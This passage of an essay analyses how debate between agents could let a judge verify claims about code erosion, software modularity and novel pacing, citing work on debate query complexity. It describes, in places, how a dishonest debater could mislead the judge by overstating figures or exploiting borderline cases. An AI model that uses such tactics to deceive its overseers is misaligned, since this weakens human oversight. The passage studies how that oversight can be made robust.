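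Computer security has a similar distinction between flaws that a few examples can prove and flaws that exist only in a total. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) classifies requirements on a system partly by how many of its runs someone must observe to show a violation.

A critic can refute "the system never writes to the network after reading a file" with one run. To refute "secrets never affect what the public sees", a critic may need two runs that look the same to the public at the start but produce different public outputs. Either run alone could show no flaw, just as either of two contradictory passages in a novel could.

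Some requirements take more runs to refute. Suppose a system protects a password by splitting it into k shares, and anyone who collects all k can reconstruct it. If each run reveals a different share, the critic needs k runs to show that the password is exposed. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement *k-safety* if at most k runs are always enough to refute it. They also give a requirement that isn't k-safety for any k, because it covers passwords split into any number of shares. Every violation still has a finite exhibit, but that exhibit can be arbitrarily large. The same was true of the ring of rooms in the hospital plan, where a larger ring needed more worksheets.

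A claim about an average is even harder to refute with examples. Suppose a company promises that the average response time over all runs of its system is at most one second, and a critic records a thousand runs in which every response took ten seconds. The promise may still be true, however many slow runs the critic records, because other runs might have enough fast responses to bring the average below a second. A single slow response would refute a promise that no response would ever take more than a second.

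One ugly function doesn't prove erosion, just as one slow run doesn't refute a claim about a program's average running time. The comparison isn't exact, because a program can have infinitely many runs, while a codebase has a limited number of functions and a critic could in principle quote them all. Programmers can also replace the total with a stricter rule, as companies can with response times. If a team bans functions with a complexity above 10, a critic can prove a violation by quoting one function. But a large, clean program would fail under that rule because of a single complicated function it needs.

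### Ten halvings

Debate can handle the total with the method that Irving and colleagues proposed for counting primes. The method works here because erosion is the ratio of two sums.

The program with 1,024 functions has an erosion of 0.68. The critic says that more than half of its complexity is in overly complex functions, and the defender denies it. The defender has to state the total mass of all the functions and the mass of those with a complexity above 10. The defender correctly gives the first total as 20,000 but gives the second as 8,000 instead of 13,600, which would make erosion 0.40.

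The defender then has to state both totals for functions 1 to 512 and again for functions 513 to 1,024. As with the primes, at least one of the new figures must be false, and the critic names a half that contains one. These are some of the steps, with the mass in functions above the cutoff:

| Halvings so far | Functions in dispute | Defender's figure | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | 8,000 | 13,600 |
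| 1 | 513 to 1,024 | 3,000 | 8,600 |
| 2 | 513 to 768 | 2,100 | 5,900 |
| 5 | 673 to 704 | 700 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 700 | 200 | 1,425 |

After ten halvings, the dispute is about function 700 alone. The judge opens it, counts 91 branches and 240 lines, and calculates 92 × √240, or about 1,425. The defender claimed 200, so the critic wins. At each earlier step, the judge only had to check that the scores claimed for the two halves added up to the score claimed for the whole.

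A critic who challenged a truthful defender would end up disputing a function whose mass the defender had stated correctly, and would lose. The judge measures one function whether or not the defender is truthful.

The defender has to give both totals each time, because overstating the mass of simple functions lowers erosion just as hiding complex ones does. The debaters also need to number the functions in a way that neither can manipulate, such as by file name and then by line. Otherwise the defender could leave function 700 off the list. The debaters also need a rounding rule, since √240 isn't a whole number.

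Every new pair of figures must add up to a total that the defender has already stated, so if that total is false, at least one of its halves must be false too. This defender therefore gains nothing by making up details along the way, whereas a liar questioned about a schedule can.

A free program can measure erosion almost instantly, so no debate is needed for that. Chapados and colleagues ran such a program after every change the agents made. The halving method becomes useful when measuring each part takes a person's time. Suppose we wanted to know how long an experienced programmer would need to understand the whole codebase, one function after another. At 15 minutes each, testing all 1,024 functions would take 256 hours. In a debate, the programmer would only have to study one function, provided the debaters could predict the times accurately.

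### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask how much a judge has to read to decide any yes-or-no question about an input of n bits, not just questions about sums. Two debaters, who both see the entire input, take turns writing bits, one arguing for "yes" and the other for "no". The judge then reads some bits of the input or of the debaters' record, choosing each one after seeing the last, and gives a verdict. The *debate query complexity* of a question is the smallest number of bits the judge has to read for the honest debater to always be able to win. Only the bits the judge reads count, so the record can be any length.

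Their upper limit depends on the size of a *circuit* that answers the question. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and returns one. An AND gate, for example, returns 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If a circuit with s gates can answer the question, the debate query complexity is at most log₂ s + 3. The debate that proves this has three steps:

1. Alice, who argues for "no", writes down the output of every gate in the circuit.
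2. Bob, who argues for "yes", names one gate.
3. The judge reads the number of that gate, the output Alice gave for it, and its two inputs. Bob wins if the output doesn't follow from the inputs, or if he named the final gate and Alice's own output there is "yes". Otherwise Alice wins.

Reading the gate's number takes log₂ s bits, and reading its output and two inputs takes three more. If the right answer is "no", Alice can write down the true outputs and Bob has nothing to point to. If the right answer is "yes", a record in which every output follows from its inputs must end in "yes", so Alice has to either write "yes" at the end or include an output that doesn't follow from its inputs, and Bob can point to either.

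For the program with 1,024 functions, suppose the input gives each function's mass as a 32-bit number, plus one bit marking whether its complexity is above 10, for a total of 33,792 bits. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 160 gates, so a circuit that calculates both totals and compares them needs roughly 360,000 gates. Bob can name any of these gates with 19 bits, and the judge reads 22 bits in total. Calculating the masses from the source code would take many more gates, but a circuit a thousand times as large would add only ten bits.

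The ten halvings are a slower version of the same idea. Each time, the critic chooses one of two halves, and the ten choices together form a ten-bit address that picks out one function among 1,024. Since Alice writes down everything in advance, Bob can give the whole address at once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse debates that, like the halvings, move down through a circuit one gate at a time. The judge in these debates reads at most d + 1 bits, where d is the circuit's depth, the number of gates on the longest path through it. This limit is low for shallow circuits, but for a circuit with n² gates and a depth of n, it is n + 1 bits, compared with 2 log₂ n + 3 under the other limit.

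### Why it can't be much less

Where a judge looks next may depend on the bits already read. There is one possible place to look first, then two, then four, and so on, so a judge who reads ℓ bits can look in at most 2^ℓ − 1 places over all possible debates. Suppose the right answer depends on every one of the input's n bits. If the judge never reads a certain bit in any debate, changing it can change the right answer but not the verdict. So ℓ has to be at least log₂ n. For the 33,792 bits that describe the 1,024 functions, the judge has to read at least 16 bits, and 22 are enough.

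For an input of a million bits, the judge must read at least 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure of around 20 bits for any question is a little low, because their upper limit grows with the circuit. The limit is 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates and 43 for one with a trillion, which is still very little to read.

They also prove that the questions a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by letting the computer use a polynomial amount of advice, which can depend on the input's length but not its content. One half of the proof starts with an ordinary debate that a fast judge can decide by reading all of it. Alice then writes out every step of that judge's calculation, Bob points to a mistake, and the real judge checks only that step.

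The other half starts with a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n. Over all possible debates, that judge can look in only polynomially many places. The debaters can skip the rounds the judge never looks at, which leaves a record of polynomial length. The advice is a table, also of polynomial length, that lists where the judge looks next in every case.

So for any question that debate can settle in principle, the judge needs to read very little. Nobody has found a question that a computer can answer quickly but that requires the judge to read much more than the minimum, and finding one would be a breakthrough. A proof that the judge must read at least log₂ n + 6 bits to settle some question in NP would show that the question needs a circuit with at least 8n gates. The best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is about 5n gates.

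A judge who uses randomness to choose which bits to read can't do much better. If the answer depends on all n bits, the judge still has to read at least log₂ n − 3 of them to be right two thirds of the time.

Coin tosses can save memory instead. Gezer (2026), in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, considers a judge whose memory stays the same size however long the input is. One debater describes a calculation by a machine that reads the input in several places at once. The judge secretly picks one of these places and checks only what the debater reports about it, so any lie about the input might be exposed. Repeating the process makes the chance of missing every lie as small as desired. With four places and an allowed error of 1%, Gezer's proof uses 35 repetitions, however long the input is. The method works for every question in P, but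 it doesn't reduce how much the judge has to read, because the judge must follow the whole debate.

### What the result assumes

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. They don't need it for erosion, because an ordinary computer can calculate every mass and sum. For harder questions, Alice may be unable to work out the true outputs, or Bob may be unable to find the false one, as happens with obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much a judge would have to read if the debaters had limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models would need as little reading as the theory predicts.

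Alice's record can also be very long. For the totals of the 1,024 functions, it has 360,000 bits, or about 45 kilobytes. That is trivial for a computer, but a person would never write it out, and the record for a complicated question could be enormous. The halving method avoids most of this work because the defender gives only 20 pairs of half totals, but the debaters have to take turns ten times.

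The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that everybody agrees on exactly what the question is. Even for erosion, the debaters have to settle whether test code counts, which lines are source lines and which tool counts the branches. Orlanski and colleagues give GPT 5.3 Spark an average erosion of 0.68, while the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's website gives 0.59 for what appears to be the same version of the same agent. The difference presumably comes from how erosion was measured or averaged. Two debaters using different methods could honestly disagree about every function in a program.

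Such disagreements matter more when the true erosion is close to one half. If it is 0.68, a defender who wants to make it look lower than one half by overstating the simple functions has to more than double their mass, and even a careless judge would notice that in a single function. If it is 0.505, adding just over 2% to each simple function is enough. A judge with an exact formula can still catch this, but if careful people's measurements of the same function differed by 5%, the judge could not tell this defender from an honest one.

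## A codebase that is badly divided: the Mozilla redesign

A program can be hard to change even if every function in it is short and simple. If its files depend heavily on one another, a programmer who edits one may have to check or edit dozens more. Programmers call such an architecture tangled, usually meaning that the same program could have been divided much better.

Netscape built the web browser Mozilla as a commercial product and published the source code in 1998. Mozilla's developers then redesigned it to be more *modular*, so that its parts depended less on one another. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2005) compared the browser before and after the redesign with the Linux operating system, which programmers had developed in the open. Mozilla was significantly less modular than Linux before the redesign and significantly more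 modular afterwards.

The redesign is better evidence that Mozilla was badly divided than the comparison with Linux is, because the versions before and after it are the same product. A browser may need more connections between its parts than an operating system does, so the comparison with Linux couldn't show by itself that Mozilla was badly divided.

### What propagation cost measures

MacCormack and colleagues recorded the dependencies in a *design structure matrix*, a square table with a row and a column for every source file and a mark wherever one file uses another. They used it to calculate *propagation cost*, the average share of a program's files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through a chain of dependencies.

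Suppose a browser has six files. Settings uses Window to redraw the screen when the user picks new colours. A programmer reverses this one dependency, so Window looks up the colours in Settings instead. The table shows, for each file, how many files, including itself, could affect it if they changed.

| File | Uses, before | Files that could affect it, before | Uses, after | Files that could affect it, after |
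|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window | Page | 5 | Page, Settings | 5 |
| Page | Fonts, Network | 5 | Fonts, Network | 4 |
| Network | Settings | 5 | Settings | 2 |
| Settings | Window | 5 | nothing | 1 |
| Mail | Network | 6 | Network | 3 |
| Fonts | nothing | 1 | nothing | 1 |

The first design has 27 such pairs out of a possible 36, so its propagation cost is 75%. The second has 16, or 44%. Both designs have six direct dependencies, so counting those would not distinguish them.

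Real programs can have few direct dependencies but many indirect ones. *How maintainable is the Firefox codebase?* (2013) reports that in Firefox, the browser that grew out of Mozilla, a change to one file could directly affect 10 files on average and indirectly affect more than 2,300. The files were becoming simpler on average and had fewer direct dependencies, but propagation cost stayed about the same. A critic who looked only for overly complex functions might have concluded that Firefox was getting easier to maintain.

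Because propagation cost is a total, debaters can repeatedly split a disputed figure in half, as with erosion, until they disagree about a single pair of files. A critic who says that a change to Settings could affect Mail can prove it by showing a chain of dependencies between them. A defender who denies this can commit to a list of every file that Settings could affect. If the list is incomplete, the critic can name a file outside it that uses a file inside it.

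A high figure still doesn't prove that the program is badly divided, since some programs may need that many connections. In the small browser, the second design proves that the first could have been better.

### Naming a rival design

The claim "this program could be divided better" has a witness, which is the better design. For Mozilla, that witness is an entire browser.

The judge doesn't have to read all the code. Irving and colleagues suggest that when answers are very long, the debaters should commit to them at the start and then reveal small parts of either answer. A dispute over two designs has the same structure as their example debate over whether to vacation in Alaska or Bali. The defender stands by the existing program, the critic presents a rival, and the defender looks for a flaw in it.

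Irving and colleagues would end the debate when a debater resigns because they don't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. They would not end it as soon as the judge feels ready to decide, because Bali may look like the obvious holiday choice until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Similarly, a judge comparing software designs will nearly always think a diagram with few arrows looks better than a tangled one, at least until somebody asks how the new browser prints a page.

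The defender's best objection is often that the rival doesn't do something the old program did. If the old browser displays a web page correctly and the new one doesn't, the judge can open the page in both. The defender only has to show the input that fails, but the judge has to run the programs, not just read excerpts.

For this to work, the critic has to write the rival in full. A critic who offers only a sketch can answer every objection by adding to it. Rewriting a program to win an argument would once have been far too much work, but AI agents have made it much easier. For the comparison of the Spring and OfficeFloor frameworks, Sagenschneider had an AI agent convert an existing web application from one to the other, then checked both versions with the same tests.

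A bug in the rival program doesn't prove that it is badly divided, because fixing the bug might not add any dependencies. The critic should be allowed to fix such bugs a limited number of times, just as a defender may correct a schedule, provided that the repaired program still has the propagation cost the critic claimed.

A defender may also miss a bug. The judge would then accept a rival that looks better partly because it does less.

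### Why nobody can show that a design is the best

The defender might claim that no better division exists. The critic then has to present one, and failure to do so is good evidence for the defender only if better divisions are reasonably easy to find.

They can be very hard to find, even if nobody changes any code and the only question is which files to group together. A standard measure of a grouping is *modularity*, which compares the links inside the groups with the number expected if the links were random. Brandes, Delling and colleagues, in *Maximizing Modularity is hard*, write it as a sum over all groups:

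Q = Σ [ (links inside the group) / m − ( (link ends in the group) / 2m )² ]

Here m is the total number of links. The small browser has six links and so twelve link ends. If Window, Page and Fonts form one group and the other three files form another, each group has two links inside it and six link ends. Q is then 2 × (2/6 − (6/12)²), or about 0.17. Putting all six files in one group gives a Q of 0.

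Reversing the dependency between Settings and Window lowers propagation cost from 75% to 44% but leaves modularity at 0.17, because modularity ignores the direction of a link.

Brandes and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network has a division that scores at least K is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check the score of a given division, so a division that scores at least K is a witness. But a method that always found the best division quickly could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly.

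Their proof starts with a puzzle about dividing numbers into sets of three with equal sums. For example, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 can form two sets that each add up to 7. These numbers total 14, so to turn the puzzle into a network, they build two clusters of 14 points each and link every point to all the others in its cluster. They then add a point for each number and link it to that many points in each cluster, so the point for a 3 is linked to three points in each.

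They show that in networks built this way, the best division keeps each cluster whole, puts different clusters in different groups, and assigns each extra point to one of the clusters. All such divisions cut the same number of links, so only sharing out the extra points more evenly can raise the score. The division with the highest score therefore solves the puzzle. In the example, sums of 7 and 7 give a score of 0.43333, while sums of 6 and 8 give 0.43329. Trial and error can solve the puzzle, but no known method is fast for every large one.

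The claim that no division reaches K may have no short proof, like the claim that no schedule works. *The parameterised complexity of computing the maximum modularity of a graph* (2018) reports that it is NP-hard even to guarantee a score within any fixed factor of the maximum, so in the worst case a much better division can also be hard to find.

These are worst cases, but the popular methods often miss the best division of ordinary networks too. *Heuristic Modularity Maximization Algorithms for Community Detection Rarely Return an Optimal Partition* (Aref, Mostajabdaveh and Chheda, 2023) tested eight of them on 80 networks with at most 2,812 links. On average, a method found a best division for 19.4% of the networks. The most successful method, Combo, found one for 55%.

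Divisions with nearly equal scores can also look different. In a network of Facebook friends, the best division had 28 groups and a score of 0.7157714, while Combo's had 13 groups and a score of 0.7157709. Aref and colleagues knew the best scores because they also used an exact method, which is practical only for fairly small networks. *Bayan Algorithm* (2022) presents another exact method with the same limitation.

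All this is a bigger problem for a defender who claims that a design is the best possible than for a critic who calls it tangled. The critic only has to find a clearly better design and can ignore tiny differences. A real redesign can also change the links themselves, as the Mozilla developers did, which gives the critic more ways to improve the program and the defender far more designs to rule out.

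### A loop of dependencies

A critic who has no rival design can still show the judge something smaller, such as a loop of dependencies. In the first version of the small browser, Window uses Page, Page uses Network, Network uses Settings, and Settings uses Window, so a change to any of these files could affect all the others. The critic can prove the loop by quoting four lines of code, and the judge can check each line separately.

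A defender who says there are no loops can commit to an ordered list of all the files, where each file uses only files further down the list. If the program has a loop, at least one file in the loop must use a file higher up the list, and the critic can point to the line of code where it does.

But a loop proves only a local fault. If ten files in a 1,000-file program form a loop and the other 990 are independent, the propagation cost is about 0.1%. If the 1,000 files instead form a single chain, each using the next, there is no loop, but the propagation cost is about 50%. A judge who learned only whether each program had a loop would wrongly conclude that the first was more tangled.

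### A change that affects many files

Another small exhibit is a change that ought to be easy but isn't. Software engineers have based a review method on such changes, the Software Architecture Analysis Method (SAAM). In *Scenario-Based Analysis of Software Architecture*, Kazman, Abowd and colleagues argue that there is little value in asking how modifiable a system is in general. They imagine a program that reads its colours from a file at startup but has its fonts fixed in the code. It is easy to modify if the owner wants new colours but hard if the owner wants new fonts.

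The reviewers therefore collect *scenarios*, one-sentence descriptions of how people might want to use or change the system. For each scenario the system doesn't already support, they list the parts and connections that somebody would have to add or alter. They also look for parts that somebody would have to alter for several unrelated scenarios, which suggests those parts do too many jobs. In a later method, the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), reviewers also use scenarios but examine how qualities such as speed and ease of modification affect one another.

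A scenario is short to state, but the claim that it requires many edits is harder to verify. Suppose a critic says that adding a dark colour scheme to a browser would mean editing at least 40 files. This is a claim about every possible way of making the change, so a defender can refute it by writing a version that edits only three. The critic can respond by pointing to a screen that stays white in that version. If the defender has no three-file version, the critic can list 40 files that each set their own background colour, and the defender can dispute any one of them. In either case, the judge has to check only one screen or one file.

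The defender may instead reply that nobody will ever ask for the change. Lassing, Rijsenbrij and van Vliet studied how well people predict such requests (*How Well can we Predict Changes at Architecture Design Time?*). In 1999, they reviewed the architecture of a system for processing import declarations to Dutch Customs, a project that took an estimated 60 person-years or more. They asked the people involved which changes they expected and worked out how each would affect the system. Two years later, they compared these predictions with all 117 change requests received since the review.

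They concluded that the system's evolution was largely unpredictable. If a critic calls a request likely and a defender calls it unlikely, either may therefore be wrong, and no excerpt from the code will settle the matter. The critic can avoid some of the dispute by choosing changes that users have already requested. Past requests at least show that the examples are not far-fetched, though future requests may be different.

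Lassing and colleagues also found that architecture documents may not show the decisions that make an architecture easy or hard to change. A judge should therefore ask for excerpts from the code as well as the design documents.

### Connections that make a program faster

A defender can also admit that two parts depend closely on each other but argue that this makes the program faster. For instance, Page might read data directly from Network's memory, which avoids the time needed to copy it.

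If the critic has written a complete rival program, the judge can time both programs on the same web pages. The debaters may argue about which pages to use, but each result is easy to check. If the rival is only a sketch, the judge can time the copying step by itself, but can't tell how much it would slow down the whole program.

A judge who learns that the existing browser is 5% faster and that the rival would need edits to half as many files still has to decide which matters more. Under SAAM, the people with a stake in the system decide this, and Kazman and colleagues describe the weighting as subjective. Debaters can establish both figures with short exhibits, but the owner has to say in advance how much speed is worth.

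### What AI reviewers change

AI agents may soon decide whether code is well divided. Sagenschneider tested what happens when an AI reviewer comments on every change. Claude Opus 4.8 added the 60 business rules to both versions under five conditions, with ten runs of each, for a total of 6,000 changes. In the simplest condition, the agent received only the request. In three others, it also received, respectively, a plea for well-structured code, an automatic quality check, and the formula for a structural score. In the last, a second agent reviewed the structure of each change, and the first agent then revised its work.

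The total complexity of the finished programs varied by at most 20% on any of four measures, but its location varied much more. In the Spring version, the most frequently edited file received 34% of all changes when the agent had no extra instructions and 12% when it had the formula. Across the four Spring conditions without a reviewer, that file's share of changes varied by 110% of its average, while propagation cost varied by only 17%. Instructions seem to affect where an agent puts new code more than how far a change can spread.

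The OfficeFloor version already kept its rules in separate functions, and instructions hardly changed this. The AI reviewer did change it, by bringing related pieces together. This raised the most edited file's share of changes from 11% to 15% and the most complex file's share of complexity from 9% to 14%. The number of files and the average number of connections between classes stayed almost the same. A permanent guide told the agent to write small functions in the OfficeFloor version, so the framework may not be the only reason the other instructions had so little effect.

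Spreading the rules out may not have been better. A new agent asked to work out the rules from the finished code recovered 3.7 percentage points more of them from the Spring version. Changes to the Spring version also cost 15 cents less on average and took 48 seconds less. These differences are small, and the disadvantages of concentrated code might appear only after hundreds of changes. Still, a critic who used these programs to argue that rules belong in separate functions could cite better structural scores, but would have to explain worse results on cost, speed and comprehension.

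The reviewer didn't prevent the agent from breaking existing features. Over the last 12 requests, the share of Spring programs that passed every test so far was 27% without a reviewer and 3% with one. For OfficeFloor, it was 33% without and 13% with. The newest rule worked at least 98% of the time in both versions, so most failures came from older rules that the agent had broken. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only ten runs of each kind and results tended to be either very good or very bad.

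The reviewer saw the request and the edited lines but not the tests, and it was asked to judge structure. In a debate over a rival design, the defender of the old program has a reason to look for the kind of damage this reviewer let through.

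## A novel that drags

Readers say a novel drags when it spends too many pages on too little. This complaint is harder to support than the complaint that a program is badly divided, because programmers at least agree on what a file is and when one file uses another. People who study fiction don't fully agree on how to divide a novel into parts or how to measure the pace of each part.

### What critics mean by pace

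Much of the vocabulary for describing pace comes from the French literary theorist Gérard Genette. In a *scene*, events take roughly as long to happen as to read, as in a conversation. A *summary* covers weeks or months in a paragraph, and an *ellipsis* skips them. Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026), in *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, had AI models review stories using a similar definition of pacing as compressing and stretching time, for instance by spending pages on the few seconds a dropped glass takes to reach the floor. The criterion was how "appropriate and balanced" the result feels.

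What counts as "appropriate" depends a lot on the reader. For *Art or Artifice?* (2023), ten creative writing experts judged whether 48 short stories passed a test of pacing. Their agreement was 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The stories were complete, so missing pages can't explain the disagreement.

### How much time passes on a page

In *Why Literary Time is Measured in Minutes*, the literary scholar Ted Underwood (2018) estimated how much fictional time passes in a passage instead of using the labels. He and two graduate students read 16 passages from each of 90 novels. Each passage was about 250 words, a little less than a page. They averaged the logarithms of their estimates for each novel, so that one passage covering ten years would not dominate the average when the other fifteen covered a few minutes each. In the early eighteenth century, an average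 passage covered several days. By the twentieth, it covered about half an hour.

The three readers also compared their estimates for six novels they had all sampled. The correlation between two readers was 0.78, even though some passages had no right answer. *Ivanhoe*, for example, opens by comparing a medieval forest with what remains of it some 600 years later. Language models can make these estimates too. *Using GPT-4 to measure the passage of time in fiction* (Underwood, 2023) reports that GPT-4's estimates for 121 passages had a correlation of 0.68 with people's, and that the run cost $14.

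Debaters could therefore settle how much time passes on an average page of a novel, but this isn't the pace a reader feels. Underwood points out that *Robinson Crusoe* has plenty of violence but describes it from a distance, in summaries that cover an hour or two. A modern novel might use the same space to describe a man losing his grip on a cliff, which covers less time per page but may feel faster. So even if a critic proves that a chapter covers only four minutes, it might be the best chapter in the book.

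### How much detail each event gets

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Pacing in Long-Form Story Planning*, measured detail instead of time. Language models of that period often wrote outlines that rushed past major events and lingered over minor ones, and stories based on those outlines did the same. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to estimate which of two event descriptions was more concrete.

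The researchers had ChatGPT summarise whole chapters and single paragraphs of old books. A chapter summary was about a fortieth as long as the chapter, while a paragraph summary was nearly as long as the paragraph. They paired summaries on similar topics, cut them to similar lengths, and trained the model to identify the chapter summary as the vaguer one. To build an outline, the model repeatedly picked the vaguest point, ChatGPT broke it into smaller events, and the model rejected any that weren't concrete enough.

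Readers compared these outlines with ones in which ChatGPT had expanded every point to the same depth. They found the pacing of the new outlines more consistent in 61.5% of comparisons for short outlines and 65% for long ones. For excerpts from finished stories, the figure was 57%.

That is a modest gain, and the measure was weak. The model could tell a chapter summary from a paragraph summary 90% of the time, but on the more important test, points that readers had marked as too vague or too detailed, it was right only about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The readers who compared stories saw only about 750 words of each, though many stories were longer than 5,000 words. An excerpt of that length can show uneven pacing, but it can't show that a story drags. Wang and colleagues add that uniform pacing is only one possible goal, because authors may deliberately dwell on major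 events and hurry through the rest.

### Two genuine quotations

Suppose a novel has 40 chapters. The critic quotes one in which a family spends twenty pages choosing curtains, and the defender quotes one in which their house burns down. Both quotations are genuine, but the judge learns almost nothing from them about whether the novel drags, because the two sides could quote the same chapters whether 10 of the 40 were slow or 30 were.

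When debaters dispute a contradiction, the defender can quote a passage that explains away the one the critic quoted. Here, the novel contains both an exciting fire scene and a dull passage about curtains, and quoting one doesn't rebut the other. Neither debater has lied, so neither can catch the other in an error.

Underwood describes the same difficulty with real novels. Pace varies so much within a novel that quoting "a passage or two" would make it very hard to reach any conclusion. Underwood's sixteen passages were more informative partly because nobody picked them to suit an argument. A computer chose twelve at random, and the other four always came from the first and last 500 words.

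### A quiet chapter after a battle

Even an accurate score for every chapter may not show whether the book drags. A slow chapter in which soldiers bury their dead may be what a reader needs after a battle, but it could be tedious after three similar chapters.

Suppose two novels each have 20 exciting chapters and 20 quiet ones. One alternates them, and the other puts all the quiet ones in the middle. A method that averages chapter scores gives both novels the same score, though readers are much more likely to give up halfway through the second.

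Comedy similarly depends on position. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (Li, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) compared stand-up routines with continuations by language models. In one routine, a comedian grumbles at some length about the roundabout way schools now teach arithmetic, then jokes that it's like asking a visitor at your front door to walk around and come in through the back. An ordinary language model continuing the same routine put a punchline in nearly every segment. Scoring each segment separately for humour would probably favour the model, but the comedian's joke needs the grumbling before it.

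Scores for single points in a story are also hard to get from people. Li, Kapadia and colleagues didn't fully compare their methods with human readers, because readers disagreed so much that reliable results would have been too expensive.

### Three ways to score a book

Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, tested how well language models judge complete novels. Their benchmark, LongStoryEval, has 600 recent books averaging 121,000 tokens, or roughly 90,000 words, along with ratings and reviews from the website Goodreads. They tried three main methods on 150 of the books:

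- **Averaging chapters:** the model scores each chapter, with a summary of the earlier ones to hand, and the book's score is the average.
- **Running verdict:** the model reads chapter by chapter and revises its review and scores as it goes.
- **Summary:** the model judges the book from a plot summary, notes on the characters and a few excerpts.

The table shows how closely the models' scores matched readers' average ratings. The measure is Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

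| Model | Score | Averaging chapters | Running verdict | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Overall | 0.152 | 0.109 | 0.134 |
| GPT-4o | Plot and structure | 0.143 | 0.080 | 0.153 |
| DeepSeek-v2.5 | Overall | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.144 |
| DeepSeek-v2.5 | Plot and structure | 0.172 | 0.089 | 0.134 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Overall | 0.138 | 0.099 | 0.130 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Plot and structure | 0.196 | 0.093 | 0.112 |

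All of these correlations are low. Leaving ties aside, a correlation of 0.152 means that the model and the readers rank two randomly chosen books in the same order about 58% of the time. A small model that Yang and Jin trained on readers' reviews reached 0.277, or about 64%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

The scores for plot and structure are weak evidence about pacing, which is only one part of that category, along with twists, conflicts and the ending. Readers also did not rate plot separately, so Yang and Jin compared the plot scores with readers' ratings of the whole book.

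Judging from a summary worked about as well as averaging chapters, which is surprising because a summary leaves out much of what makes a book drag. Sixty pages of dinner parties may become one sentence. Perhaps neither method captured much about pace.

The running verdict comes closest to how a person reads, but it did worst. Yang and Jin found that a model that liked the early chapters tended to keep its good opinion even if later chapters had problems, and the same happened in reverse. Such a model could easily misjudge a novel with a strong opening and a sagging middle.

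GPT-4o also gave noticeably different scores for the same book on different runs, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, so Yang and Jin averaged five runs. Models disagreed with one another too. GPT-4o described the storytelling in a fantasy novel called *Remedial Magic* as "well-paced", a small Llama model wrote that some sections felt rushed, and Yang and Jin's own model described the pacing as "somewhat slow". All three gave the plot 3.5 out of 5, so a judge who saw only the scores would think the models agreed.

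Liu and colleagues had similar trouble with shorter stories. They dropped one of their three AI reviewers because 93% of its scores were a perfect 10. The other two agreed only weakly across 14 criteria, including pacing, scoring 0.206 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Turning the complaint into a count

A debate can do much more once both sides accept a definition of "drags". Suppose they agree that a novel drags if more than half its scenes change nothing in the plot. If they disagree about the number of such scenes, they can split the novel in half, choose a half where their counts differ, and repeat until they disagree about a single scene.

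They first need a list of scenes. Chapters are too inconsistent to use instead. *Storyline Trees* (2026) points out that a chapter may contain several storylines in one novel and a much narrower piece of story in another. Researchers usually define a scene as a stretch of text in which the time, place, action and characters stay about the same. In *Assessing the State of the Art in Scene Segmentation*, Zehe, Fischer and Hotho (2025) report that people dividing texts by these rules had an agreement score of 0.827, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.608 for an older set of texts.

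The debaters don't need perfect scene boundaries as long as they set them before the debate starts. They might also count words instead of scenes, because a critic who splits one dull dinner into three scenes triples its weight in a count of scenes but doesn't change its word count.

A judge can't tell from a scene alone whether it matters. For example, a woman may put a letter in a drawer, and nothing may come of it until her son finds it twenty chapters later. A critic who says a scene changes nothing is therefore making a claim about the rest of the book. The defender can refute that claim by quoting the passage where the son finds the letter, and the judge then reads both passages.

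Instead of halving, the judge could check scenes drawn at random. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far a random sample is likely to be off. If the sample has n scenes, the chance that its share of useless scenes differs from the true share by more than t is at most

2e^(−2nt²).

For an error of at most 10 percentage points, t is 0.1. Allowing a 5% chance of a larger error gives n = (ln 40) / 0.02, or about 185 scenes, however long the book is. This number is cautious; the usual approximation gives about 96.

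Sampling 185 scenes would not reduce the judge's reading for an ordinary novel. At 800 words each, they total 148,000 words, far more than the average book in LongStoryEval. Sampling helps only with something much longer, such as a series with thousands of scenes. With halving, the judge needs only the disputed scene and whatever the debaters quote about it.

But halving is more vulnerable to borderline cases. Suppose that of 1,000 scenes, 400 clearly change nothing, 400 clearly change something, and people could reasonably disagree about the other 200. The critic says 600 scenes change nothing and the defender says 400. Halving leads them to one of the debatable scenes, and the judge's opinion of that scene decides the verdict on the book. A random sample would show the judge that about a fifth of the scenes are debatable and that the answer depends on how those scenes are counted.

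The critic can avoid this by claiming less. If the critic claims only that more than 300 scenes change nothing, a defender who denies it has to give a total of 300 or lower, even though 400 scenes clearly change nothing. The critic can then steer the halving to one of those 400.

### Is the definition right?

Even if the debaters agree on the count, they may still disagree about whether it measures dragging. A comic novel may be full of scenes that change nothing but that no reader would want to lose. A thriller can change something in every scene and still be tiresome if the change is always another ambush. The count is also the same regardless of where the scenes fall, so a novel that alternates quiet and exciting chapters could have the same count as one that puts all the quiet chapters in the middle.

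A definition based on runs would fix the last problem. Suppose a novel drags if it has at least eight scenes in a row that change nothing. The critic can then show just those eight scenes, and the defender can break the run by showing that one of them matters later. This is nearly as easy to debate as a contradiction. But the definition isn't necessarily better, because those eight scenes could be the funniest in the comic novel.

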